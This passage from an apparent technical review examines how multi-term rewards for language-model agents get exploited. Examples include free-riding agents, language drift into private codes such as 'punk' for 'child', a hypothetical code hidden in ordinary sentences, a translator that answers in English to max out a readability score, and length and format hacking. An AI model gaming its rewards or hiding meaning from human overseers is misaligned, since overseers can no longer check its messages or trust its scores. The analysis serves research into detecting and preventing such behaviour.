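If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a thinker gets 0 when its help doesn't change the solver's score. It gets −1 when its help leads a solver that would have been right to answer wrongly.

With GRPO, this raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark by 1.0 to 2.2 points over a shared reward in all four models tested. On the smaller AMC23 set, three models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. The method needs extra runs without the thinker, so the comparison did not use equal computation. It can't be applied directly to the solver, because without a solver there is no answer. The same would be true of the arbiter in the deliberating team.

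An agent that gets credit for other agents' work has less reason to contribute. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, observed this in two agents that shared a reward, one that planned and one that reasoned. After training, the reasoning agent often just summarised or copied the planner's messages, and sometimes wrote nothing. To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to a message and recorded how much the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell sharply during training, and accuracy on MATH500 went from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent.

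The shared reward was only part of the cause. The training objective also divided each update by the number of turns in the conversation, which favoured short exchanges. Removing that division helped but did not solve the problem. Accuracy reached 78.4 per cent with additional credit for influential messages and a reward for restarting the reasoning when earlier steps had gone wrong.

Older research on teams of learning agents offers other ways to divide credit. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes methods that split an estimate of the team's success among the agents, and others that reward each agent for its marginal contribution. A single team reward is still common. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) includes systems that give every agent the same team reward and don't directly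 address free-riding.

### Results and missing tests

Shi and colleagues tested their three agents on two sets of multi-step reasoning questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and on MeetingBank, a set of meeting records. The strongest of their six baselines was REALM, a model that retrieves documents. All figures except the time are percentages.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MeetingBank | Consistency | Seconds per question |
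|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.3 | 58.7 | 51.2 | 65.8 | 2.1 |
| REALM | 72.4 | 67.8 | 61.7 | 73.8 | 3.8 |
| Deliberating team | 79.1 | 73.0 | 70.4 | 87.3 | 3.9 |

Accuracy was 14.3 to 19.2 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5's. Shi and colleagues call these differences "relative improvement", but the gains relative to GPT-3.5's scores are 24 to 38 per cent. The gains over REALM were 6.7, 5.2 and 8.7 points. Both baselines were several years old by the end of 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the team would do against newer models.

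The largest gain over REALM was 13.5 points in consistency, which measures how much the results of five successive attempts overlap. A system that gives the same wrong answer five times would get a perfect consistency score, so a penalty that rewards agreement could raise this figure without improving accuracy. In this case, accuracy also rose.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reward, because the full system also had retrieval, several agents and the self-game rule. Removing retrieval lowered consistency by 12.2 points, and removing the self-game rule lowered accuracy by 8.9. Shi and colleagues also ran the system without the reward model, but they show the result only in a chart, without giving the number.

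The researchers say they chose the main settings by "preliminary validation rather than exhaustive search" because their computing power was limited. They report no results for other values of the 0.6 and 0.4 weights. These weights are only nominal, and the easy Japanese case, discussed later, shows how much that matters. They ran each system ten times on the test questions and averaged the results, but did no significance tests or detailed error analysis.

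Shi and colleagues also did not test for reward gaming. Copying passages, negating a fact, changing the subject, pleasing the arbiter and suppressing dissent are exploits inferred from the formulas, and they do not report observing any of them. A basic test would be to negate one fact in each of a set of correct viewpoints and count how many still pass the 0.75 threshold.

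## Agents rewarded for success, brevity and readable messages

Agents in a team usually cooperate by sending each other text. If their reward depends only on whether the team completes its task, they have no incentive to use words in the ordinary way. Words can take on new meanings and grammar can break down, as long as the other agent still reacts correctly. Researchers call this language drift. It makes messages hard for people to check, and an agent with a private language may be useless to a partner that has not learned it. Long messages also take more time and cost more money, but penalizing length gives agents another reason to abandon ordinary sentences. Some developers therefore add a reward term for readable messages.

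### A translation game

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured language drift with a game for two small translation models. The first agent reads a French image caption and sends an English message. The second sees only that message and writes the caption in German. Both had already learned to translate ordinary text, so the first agent's messages started out as English. Lee and colleagues then rewarded the first agent according to the probability the second assigned to the correct German caption. The data included an English version of every caption, so the researchers could score the messages as well as the German translations.

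| Further training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, task reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With a language-model term | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| With language-model and image terms | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Training both agents for the task raised the German score by 8.2 points and more than halved the English score. Training only the second agent had already added 6.1 points, so most of the gain did not require drift. One first agent used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions whose English version had "child". It described a child on a rock as "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and its partner produced the correct German. The messages also grew so long that Lee and colleagues had to cap their length.

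To limit the drift, they added two terms to the first agent's reward:

$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid m) + \beta_{\text{LM}} \log p_{\text{LM}}(m) + \beta_G \log p_G(\text{image} \mid m)$$

where $m$ is the message and $p_B$ is the second agent's probability. The middle term rewards text that a language model finds probable. The last uses a model that matches captions to pictures, and rewards messages that identify the right picture.

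A message can be probable English and still have the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues imagine agents that say "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. In their experiments, an agent trained with the language-model term but not the image term overused common words and quotation marks. Adding the image term made the messages slightly less probable but closer to the true English captions. Both terms also improved the German, so in this game clearer messages did not reduce task performance.

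*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reports a similar trade-off in the same game, with a gain of 11.32 points in German and a loss of 10.2 in English. It counters the drift by changing the training procedure instead of adding a reward term.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) also changed the procedure in *Deal or No Deal?*, where they trained agents to bargain over books, hats and balls. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human dialogues. When both then learned from rewards, their language diverged from human language. The researchers therefore kept one agent fixed and gave the other an imitation update after every four reinforcement learning updates. The agent trained with rewards averaged 7.1 points out of 10 against its fixed partner and 4.3 against people. An agent trained only to imitate averaged 4.7 against people. The agent trained with rewards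 got slightly better deals when it reached agreement with people, but it reached agreement less often.

### The three terms in Optima

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *OPTIMA*, applied a reward for success, brevity and readability to larger language models. They trained one model, Llama 3 8B, to play both agents in a conversation. In some tasks each agent has only part of the information needed to answer a question. In others, one agent proposes a solution and the other criticises it. A conversation $\tau$ earns

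$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - \lambda_{\text{token}} \frac{\text{tokens}(\tau)}{\text{tokens in the longest conversation}} + \frac{\lambda_{\text{loss}}}{L(\tau)}$$

The task score runs from 0 to 1 and measures either whether the answer is correct or how much its words overlap with the correct answer. "The longest conversation" means the longest one the model has produced for the same question.

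$L$ is the original, untrained model's highest loss on any single turn of the conversation. A language model's loss is normally the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each token. A loss of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.37 per token, and a loss of 5 to 0.007. Using the worst turn prevents agents from hiding one unreadable message among several clear ones.

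The weight on tokens was between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the task, and the weight on readability was between 0.6 and 1. With a token weight of 0.6, a conversation half as long as the longest gains 0.3. The gain is the same whether the longest has 1,000 tokens or 50, so the pressure to be brief does not weaken as conversations get shorter.

Chen and colleagues use the reward to choose training data. In each of six rounds, the model holds several conversations about every question. In one version, it then learns to imitate the best conversation for each question, if its reward is high enough. A second version uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of alternative next messages in the same conversation, where one message led to higher rewards than the other. A third version alternates between the two.

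The prompts encourage the agents to use shorthand. They include a warning that too many tokens will make the agents fail and an instruction to use their "agent communication language", but also a request for understandable messages. To get a variety of styles at the start, the researchers collected more than 20 message formats, such as lists and tables. They removed Morse code and binary by hand.

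### A private shorthand

Suppose two agents have to say which of two films is newer. One knows that the first film came out in 1968, and the other knows that the second came out in 2011. They could write full sentences or exchange labelled fields, such as "release: 1968". They could also learn a code in which "qf" means the 1960s and "zt" means the 2010s. A less obvious code would use ordinary sentences, with "Let me check the release date" for the 1960s and "Let me look up the release date" for the 2010s.

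The table gives invented lengths and losses for these four options, all of which lead to the correct answer. The weights are 0.6 for tokens and 1 for readability.

| Messages | Tokens | Worst-turn loss | Success and brevity | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 100 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Labelled fields | 40 | 1.25 | 0.76 | 1.56 |
| Letter code | 10 | 5.00 | 0.94 | 1.14 |
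| Code in ordinary sentences | 20 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 1.68 |

Without the readability term, the letter code gets the highest reward. With it, the letter code gets the lowest, because the original model assigns "qf" a very low probability. The code in ordinary sentences now gets the highest reward, because the readability term measures only how probable the words are, not whether they have their normal meaning. This code would mislead a human reader more than "qf" would.

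A code works only if both agents know it, so a model is unlikely to find a complete code by chance. It could still develop one gradually, as the translation agents did with "punk". Having one model play both agents may make this easier, since anything it learns as a sender is also available to it as a receiver.

Testing meanings directly is one way to detect such codes. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests agents on the same events, certifies the terms they apply in the same way, and restricts their reasoning to those terms. This reduced disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51 per cent.

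Another weakness of the formula is that its readability term has no upper limit, because it divides by the loss. If the least predictable turn in a conversation has a loss of 0.4, the conversation earns 2.5 for readability and at least 1.9 in total, even if its answer is wrong. That is more than any correct conversation in the table. Repeating text from the prompt could produce such a low loss, because language models find repetition easy to predict. In the later training rounds, the threshold for keeping a conversation applies to the total reward, so it would not exclude this one. Chen and colleagues report no such behaviour, and their task scores generally rose.

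### What the terms did in training

On 2WikiMultihopQA, where each agent holds part of the evidence, the version that alternates imitation and DPO scored 74.2 out of 100 and used 54.9 tokens per question. Untrained agents that debated in ordinary language scored 25.9 and used 543.7 tokens. The score on HotpotQA rose from 28.4 to 55.6. On the MATH benchmark, the trained agents scored 29.3 and the debating agents scored 29.8, but the trained agents used about a third as many tokens.

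Much of the improvement may come from training on the task, which the debating agents had not had. The skill carried over to some extent. A model trained by imitation on HotpotQA scored 56.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 72.4 for one trained on 2WikiMultihopQA itself.

Agents can also save many tokens without training. A prompt that asked for concise formats cut the debate from 543.7 tokens to 117.7 and lowered the score by only 1.2 points, although the score on TriviaQA fell by about ten. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that much of the redundancy in untrained agents' messages comes from the conventions of ordinary prose.

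Chen and colleagues removed the token penalty and the readability term in turn. ARC-C is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | Reward | 2Wiki score | Tokens | ARC-C accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | All terms | 72.4 | 61.2 | 74.1 | 92.2 |
| | No token penalty | 72.4 | 290.3 | 74.2 | 579.6 |
| | No readability term | 69.7 | 45.4 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| DPO | All terms | 66.1 | 35.9 | 74.5 | 97.8 |
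| | No token penalty | 72.9 | 183.3 | 75.5 | 266.0 |
| | No readability term | 63.0 | 54.6 | 74.4 | 81.2 |
| Alternating | All terms | 74.2 | 54.9 | 77.1 | 88.0 |
| | No token penalty | 63.5 | 219.7 | 76.9 | 354.8 |
| | No readability term | 66.7 | 38.1 | 76.3 | 63.4 |

Without the token penalty, conversations were 2.7 to 6.3 times as long. The effect on success was inconsistent. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the score rose by 6.8 points with DPO and fell by 10.7 with alternating training. The table gives no measure of variation between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

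Removing the readability term lowered the task score in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 7.5 points, and shortened the conversations in five. Two example dialogues suggest why. Asked which of two films was newer, agents trained without the term sent each other only the years and their answers. The first agent named a film before seeing the other film's year, and happened to be right. Agents trained with the term sent lists that gave each film's name and year. On a science question about the slowest change to the Earth's surface, agents trained without the term settled on volcanoes. With the term, the first agent explained its reasoning, the second found the error, and they agreed on wind, the correct answer.

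These examples also show that "readable" means predictable to the original model, so structured data can count as readable, as well as prose. The researchers did not measure readability separately or ask people to rate it, and they tested the trained model only in conversation with itself. Pairing it with an untrained model or a person would show whether its messages still carry their ordinary meaning. In the bargaining experiment, the tests with people exposed the limits of the agent's training.

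### A pair of models and the KL trade-off

A readability term and the KL penalty both use the original model's probabilities, but they favour different policies. Suppose the original model writes one message 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. A policy that keeps these proportions has a divergence of zero and an average loss of 0.67 nats per message. A policy that always writes the first message has a divergence and an average loss of 0.51 nats each. The KL penalty therefore favours keeping the original proportions, while a term based only on loss favours always writing the most predictable message. This may be why the translation agents overused common words.

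Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Coevolving with the Other You*, trained a pair of models with a KL penalty, aiming for a better trade-off between that penalty and the task reward. Their method, CORY, starts with two copies of the same model. The "pioneer" answers a prompt, and the "observer" sees the prompt and the pioneer's answer before writing its own. If their answers are $o_1$ and $o_2$, copy $i$ receives

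$$R_i = r(q, o_1) + r(q, o_2) - \eta\, D_i$$

where $D_i$ is its own divergence from the original model and $\eta$ is the weight of the penalty. The copies swap roles every five training iterations, so both learn to answer without help and developers can deploy either one. As in the deliberating team, each gets credit for the other's work. When Ma and colleagues gave the partner's score a negative weight, which made the copies compete, task rewards were much lower.

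In one experiment, GPT-2 Large was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with $\eta$ set to 0.3. Ordinary PPO and CORY reached similar task rewards, but PPO's divergence was more than twice as high. After the words "I find it hard to believe", the PPO model wrote a string of adjectives that began "amazing marvelous marvelous marvelous". The CORY model wrote "that we've all had wonderful amazing", which is closer to a sentence but still poorly written.

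They also trained Llama-2-7b-chat on school mathematics problems and varied $\eta$ from 0.00001 to 0.01. CORY reached better combinations of task reward and divergence than PPO. It was also less sensitive to the learning rate. PPO collapsed at the higher of two rates, while CORY remained stable at both. CORY trains two models, which doubles the computation. Extra parameters alone did not explain its advantage on the film reviews, because PPO with a single model twice the size still drifted.

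Part of the observer's advantage may come from how CORY measures divergence. The observer's penalty compares it with the original model after that model has also seen the pioneer's answer. Suppose the original model would give the pioneer's answer once in a million attempts on its own, but one time in five after seeing it. A pioneer that always gives this answer has a divergence of 13.8 nats, while an observer that always repeats it has a divergence of 1.6 nats. The observer can therefore earn the same task reward as the pioneer with a much smaller penalty by copying its answer.

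This is an inference from the formula, as Ma and colleagues do not report how much the observers copied. It fits their finding that the observer had a much lower divergence than the pioneer when the models did not swap roles. Swapping limits the value of copying because each model regularly has to answer first. Without swaps, both models drifted much further than in the full method.

### Little evidence about exploitation

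Most recent research on training teams of language models addresses other questions. In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) trained one model in a team of fixed partners and rewarded it only for the team's result. Team performance rose by 4.0 to 5.4 points on average, while rewarding the model for its own correct answers sometimes made the team worse. Fixed partners cannot learn a new code for communicating, but the trained model could still find odd phrases that happen to work on them.

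*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that drift between ways of coordinating, such as dividing up a problem or debating it, and used an entropy term to make them settle on one. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, 2026) analysed mathematically what happens when a team's reward averages separate scores for each agent and does not match the real task.

Neither these studies nor the papers on Optima and CORY measure how often agents exploit a reward with several terms. Lee and colleagues counted 15 uses of "punk" with a private meaning, but they trained their small translation models without a readability term.

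It is also unclear how much success agents must give up to remain readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied the written reasoning of single models, which faces the same pressure when only the final answer earns a reward. They define drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid q) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid q)\big) \right]$$

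where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. They prove that a reward for correct answers allows unlimited drift, and that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

The second result depends heavily on the definition of drift, which covers answers as well as reasoning. A policy can therefore drift by being right more often, even if its reasoning stays the same. Suppose people who write a given piece of reasoning go on to the right answer 90 per cent of the time. A policy that writes the same reasoning but is wrong only 1 per cent of the time has drifted by 0.14 nats. If it is wrong once in a million attempts, the drift is 1.06 nats, and the drift grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts because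 the link between the reasoning and its conclusion has changed. They also note that the theorem does not show how much drift a useful level of reward requires.

In their experiments, reinforcement learning caused more drift than imitation on tasks the original model could not do. Separate runs from the same starting model also developed different language, so one model might be unable to follow another's reasoning even if both were trained on the same task. Results from the translation game and Optima are more hopeful because readability terms were associated with higher task scores in both, but ordinary language already suited those tasks.

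## Translation into easy Japanese: the term with the widest spread takes over

Some translations also need to be easy to read, such as disaster warnings for children and people still learning the language. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese. The reward was the plain sum of two scores. BLEURT is a neural network that estimates how well a translation matches a human one, and jReadability estimates how easy a Japanese text is for learners. One model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned to answer in English instead of Japanese.

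Given a sentence about how technology has changed people's lives, the model trained with GRPO wrote a simpler English sentence of 14 words. This scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, a total of 1.56. A Japanese translation from the same model after training with a repaired method scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. The sum therefore favours the English answer, and GRPO raised the reward as it was supposed to.

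The PyPI documentation for *jReadability*, a program that computes the readability score, suggests why English does so well. The program starts at 11.724 and subtracts 0.056 for each word in the average sentence. It then subtracts further amounts for the percentages of Chinese-origin words, native Japanese words, verbs and particles. Japanese texts normally score between 0.5 and 6.5. An English sentence of 14 words scores 10.9 if the program finds none of those four kinds of word in it. Ichihara and colleagues report readability on a different scale, apparently from 0 to 1, and don't explain the conversion, but a score this far beyond the easy end of the normal range would fit the 0.99.

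### What decides a term's influence

BLEURT did little to prevent this because its scores varied less than the readability scores. In GRPO, a term affects training only through how its scores differ between the responses in a group. The term's spread is the standard deviation of its scores within the group.

Ichihara and colleagues measure a term's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Let $R = R_1 + \dots + R_K$, where each term already includes its nominal weight. Let $\sigma_i$ be the spread of term $i$ and $\sigma$ the spread of the total. The advantage is $A = (R - \text{mean})/\sigma$, so

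$$\text{Cov}(R_i, A) = \frac{\text{Cov}(R_i, R)}{\sigma} = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} \text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma}.$$

The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing by $\sigma_i$ gives the correlation. If the terms are uncorrelated, the covariances between them are zero and

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2.$$

With spreads of 1 and 5, the total has a spread of $\sqrt{26}$, or 5.10. The total's correlation is 0.20 with the narrow term and 0.98 with the wide one, so the advantage ranks responses almost entirely by the wide term. Squaring the correlations gives the terms' shares of the total variance, 0.04 and 0.96. These shares add up to 1, so they are a convenient measure of effective weight.

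*What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) shows that a component's unique contribution to the variance of a composite test score is unambiguous only if the components are uncorrelated. The same applies to the terms of a summed reward. A term with a very wide spread can still dominate. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), two of three rewards are almost perfectly correlated, and the variance of the third accounts for 91.1 per cent of the total variance.

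Public rankings have long had the same problem. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined six composite indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that the declared weights often differed greatly from the components' measured importance. In many cases, correlations in the data meant that no set of non-negative weights could give the components their stated importance.

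In the translation data, the spread of Llama's scores was 0.16 to 0.23 for readability and 0.05 to 0.09 for BLEURT, depending on the kind of text. These are spreads across different source texts, whereas GRPO uses the spread between translations of one text. If the two kinds of spread are similar and the terms are uncorrelated, readability accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the variance in the combined reward, even though both terms had the same nominal weight.

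### When 0.6 counts for less than 0.4

The same calculation applies to the deliberating team's reward, which weighted factuality at 0.6 and coherence at 0.4. Shi and colleagues do not report how much either score varied, so the four responses below are invented. Their factuality scores vary a little, and their coherence scores vary more.

| Invented response | Factuality | Coherence | Weighted sum | GRPO advantage | Each term normalised |
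|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, smooth | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | +1.34 | +1.0 |
| Accurate, disjointed | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.73 | −0.45 | +0.2 |
| Less accurate, smooth | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.79 | +0.45 | −0.2 |
| Less accurate, disjointed | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.67 | −1.34 | −1.0 |

The spreads are 0.05 for factuality and 0.15 for coherence. Multiplied by the nominal weights, they become 0.03 and 0.06, which gives the total a spread of 0.067. The advantage has a correlation of 0.45 with factuality and 0.89 with coherence. Their effective weights are 20 and 80 per cent, so coherence has the larger effective weight even though factuality has the larger nominal one. Training makes the accurate but disjointed response less likely and the smooth but less accurate one more likely.

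With these nominal weights, coherence has more influence than factuality whenever its spread is more than 1.5 times as large. Changing the weights to about 0.82 for factuality and 0.18 for coherence would bring the weighted spreads in this group to the intended ratio of 6 to 4. Those weights would be wrong for a question on which the responses differ mainly in accuracy, and would become wrong here once the policy learned to write smoothly every time.

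### Normalising each term

Ichihara and colleagues' repair, MO-GRPO, normalises each term within the group before adding:

$$A^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

Every term then has a spread of 1. If the terms are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, or 0.71 when there are two. The last column of the table above shows the effect, with the 0.6 and 0.4 applied after normalising. MO-GRPO itself uses equal weights, which would give both middle responses an advantage of 0. (The section on mathematics rewards covers GDPO, a closely related method with explicit weights, and the distinctions between responses that a plain sum loses.)

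Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the group's standard deviation, doesn't solve the problem. Skipping that division rescales all the terms by the same factor, so each term's correlation with the advantage stays the same.

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on an artificial problem with 50 possible actions, each with a hidden value. Each of the three rewards was this value plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 for the first reward, 1 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The researchers also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second to make the two conflict. MO-GRPO found a better policy faster than GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which learned the second and third rewards slowly or not at all.

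This test favours normalising because the reward with the widest spread is also the least informative. When the policy tries all actions equally often, the noise in the plain sum is about three times as large as the differences in true value. After normalising, the differences in true value are about twice as large as the noise. Normalising's advantage would shrink or disappear if the reward with the widest spread were the reliable one.

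### Results in translation

In the main experiment, the researchers trained three models of about 3 billion parameters, with eight translations in each group. GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in the reward, compared each trained model's translations with the original model's, considering both accuracy and readability.

| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0 |
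| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4 |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8 |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0 |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6 |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8 |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0 |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6 |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8 |

GRPO lowered BLEURT and raised readability in all three models. It also reached the highest sum of the two scores every time, for example 1.50 for Llama against 1.35 with MO-GRPO. That sum was the original reward, so MO-GRPO did worse on it, even though the outside judge scored MO-GRPO higher. Normalising changed the objective to one closer to what the researchers wanted.

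The win rates are harder to explain than the scores. MO-GRPO left Qwen's BLEURT score unchanged and raised its readability score by only 0.01, yet the judge preferred the trained model 88.8 per cent of the time. Either the translations improved in a way that neither score measures, or the judge has a bias that favours the trained model. Ichihara and colleagues did not ask people to rate the translations.

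Larger groups of translations made the gaming worse. When the researchers raised the number per group from two to six, GRPO's readability score for Sarashina rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its BLEURT fell from 0.67 to 0.64, while MO-GRPO's scores barely changed. Model size had a less regular effect. GRPO improved readability in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen without lowering BLEURT, but it lowered BLEURT from 0.59 to 0.57 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

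The imbalance was even greater for translation into Chinese, where the spread of the readability measure, TRank, was 11 to 24 times that of BLEURT. After training with GRPO, 68.7 per cent of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7 per cent before training, and its win rate was 33.2 per cent. With MO-GRPO, 5.6 per cent of outputs were not in Chinese and the win rate was 71.7 per cent.

A KL penalty with a $\beta$ of 0.04 did not stop the GRPO model from abandoning Chinese. The original model already failed to write Chinese 14.7 per cent of the time, so a policy that produced only those outputs, in their original proportions, would diverge from it by only 1.9 nats. The penalty would be 0.08, which is small compared with typical advantages of around 1.

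Ichihara and colleagues also trained two models to follow general instructions. One reward was a learned preference score that tends to favour long answers, and the other was highest when the answer was within 10 per cent of a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The results for Llama were similar.

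The researchers consider staying near the original model the best outcome when two important goals conflict. But the policy could equally have stayed there because the terms cancelled out and it learned very little. If two normalised terms have a correlation of −0.8 with each other, each has a correlation of only 0.32 with the advantage. The experiment had no outside judge to settle which explanation is right.

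An independent use of the method supports the translation results. *ProMORNA* (2026) trained a model to design messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, with five scores as the reward. Under a plain weighted sum, predicted stability and translation efficiency rose while every other metric got worse. Training was stable with MO-GRPO, but that version also included a damping mechanism, so normalising may not be the only reason.

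### Lost priorities and amplified noise

Per-term normalisation removes any priority a designer gave a term through its scale. Suppose one response in a group of eight breaks a safety rule. After normalising, its safety score is −2.65, whether the designer set the penalty at 0.1 points or 10. If the same response is the only one to earn a small bonus for style, it gets +2.65 for that, and the two scores cancel out.

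Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights suit goals such as safety and style poorly, and suggest applying explicit weights after normalising. That would restore the order of priorities, but normalising would still remove information about how severe an offence is. A group whose worst response is slightly rude would produce the same safety advantages as one whose worst response is dangerous.

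Normalising also enlarges differences that may be meaningless. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with judge scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, even though a gap of 0.05 may only reflect the judge's inconsistency. MO-GRPO's code adds 0.0001 to each spread before dividing, which is too little to help, since a term with a spread of only 0.001 still keeps 91 per cent of its full influence. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in the update, measured as a variance, is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so halving the spread quadruples that minimum.

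Ordinary GRPO does the same to a small term whenever the main term is constant within a group. For instance, *Learning When to Think* stopped dividing by the standard deviation because tiny length differences between correct answers produced full-sized advantages.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a more damaging case in agents that carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. They earned 10 points for success and a small bonus for better predictions of what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, the bonus supplied most of the differences in reward, and the division cancelled its coefficient. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to success rates of 1 per cent or less, because the policy settled into situations that were easy to predict. Removing only the division restored the success rate to that of training without the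 bonus. Per-term normalisation would give such a bonus full influence in every group where it varied, including those where some attempts succeeded.

A direct test of noisy scores gave a mixed result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, trained a model for correct and short mathematics answers, and set about 30 per cent of the length scores to zero regardless of length. Under per-term normalisation, correctness was 5.9 points lower than with clean scores, a loss of about half the gain from training. It fell by 10.2 points, nearly the whole gain, under DVAO, a method that gives terms with a wide spread more influence. The false zeros widened the spread of the length term, so neither approach was safe. (Each figure comes from a single run.)

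In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) assume the opposite of Ichihara and colleagues, that a wide spread indicates a strong signal and a narrow one indicates noise. They normalise each term and then multiply it by its spread. This undoes the normalisation and gives the terms the same relative influence as in a plain weighted sum, so only the overall size of the advantages differs.

They compared a plain sum with per-term normalisation. In mathematics the two were nearly equal, with accuracies of 39.0 and 38.8 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model. When models learned to use software tools, normalising raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 51.0 to 53.5 per cent but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 58.4 to 44.3, below the 47.8 it had scored before training. In programming, Hu and colleagues found differences of at most 0.2 points for three of four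 model sizes and a gain of 1.6 points from per-term normalisation for the largest. Normalising seems to help most when the term with the widest spread is also the easiest to exploit, as it was in translation.

Fixed scales avoid some of these problems. Ichihara and colleagues measured each score's mean and spread once, on older translation data, and used those values throughout training. This also prevented gaming, with results only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. With a fixed scale, a group whose scores barely differ on a term gets only small advantages from that term. But the right scale varies with the kind of text, which the researchers say can make training unstable.

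### A score that measures the wrong thing

jReadability gives English a high score whatever scale is used. If the two translations from the start of this section were in the same group, the English one would lead by 0.59 in readability and trail by 0.12 in BLEURT. Normalising would put the Japanese one ahead only if the spread of readability were more than 4.9 times that of BLEURT. On the test texts it was 2.4 to 3.4 times for Llama, so the English one would still score higher overall. BLEURT is not a safe measure of accuracy either, if the title of *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) is correct.

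In the Chinese experiment, Ichihara and colleagues also corrected the score itself, by giving a very bad readability score to any output that a language detector did not recognise as Chinese. With this correction, the share of non-Chinese outputs under ordinary GRPO fell from 68.7 to 1.2 per cent, lower than the 5.6 per cent for MO-GRPO without it. GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2 to 71.5 per cent. Using MO-GRPO with the correction raised the win rate only slightly more, to 74.0 per cent.

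## Mathematics with length and format rewards: the easy terms win

The readability score in the translation case misjudged English text. Training can also go wrong when every score is accurate, if some are much easier to raise than others. For mathematics problems, developers often reward a model for answering correctly, using a required format and staying within a length limit. The model can learn to meet the format and length requirements in a few dozen training steps, but learning to solve harder problems takes much longer.

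Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 problems. The reward was the sum of three terms, each with a weight of 1. Accuracy is 1 if the final answer matches the known one. Format is 1 if the response consists only of a reasoning block and an answer block. Length is 1 up to 2,800 tokens and falls to 0 at 3,000, where generation stops.

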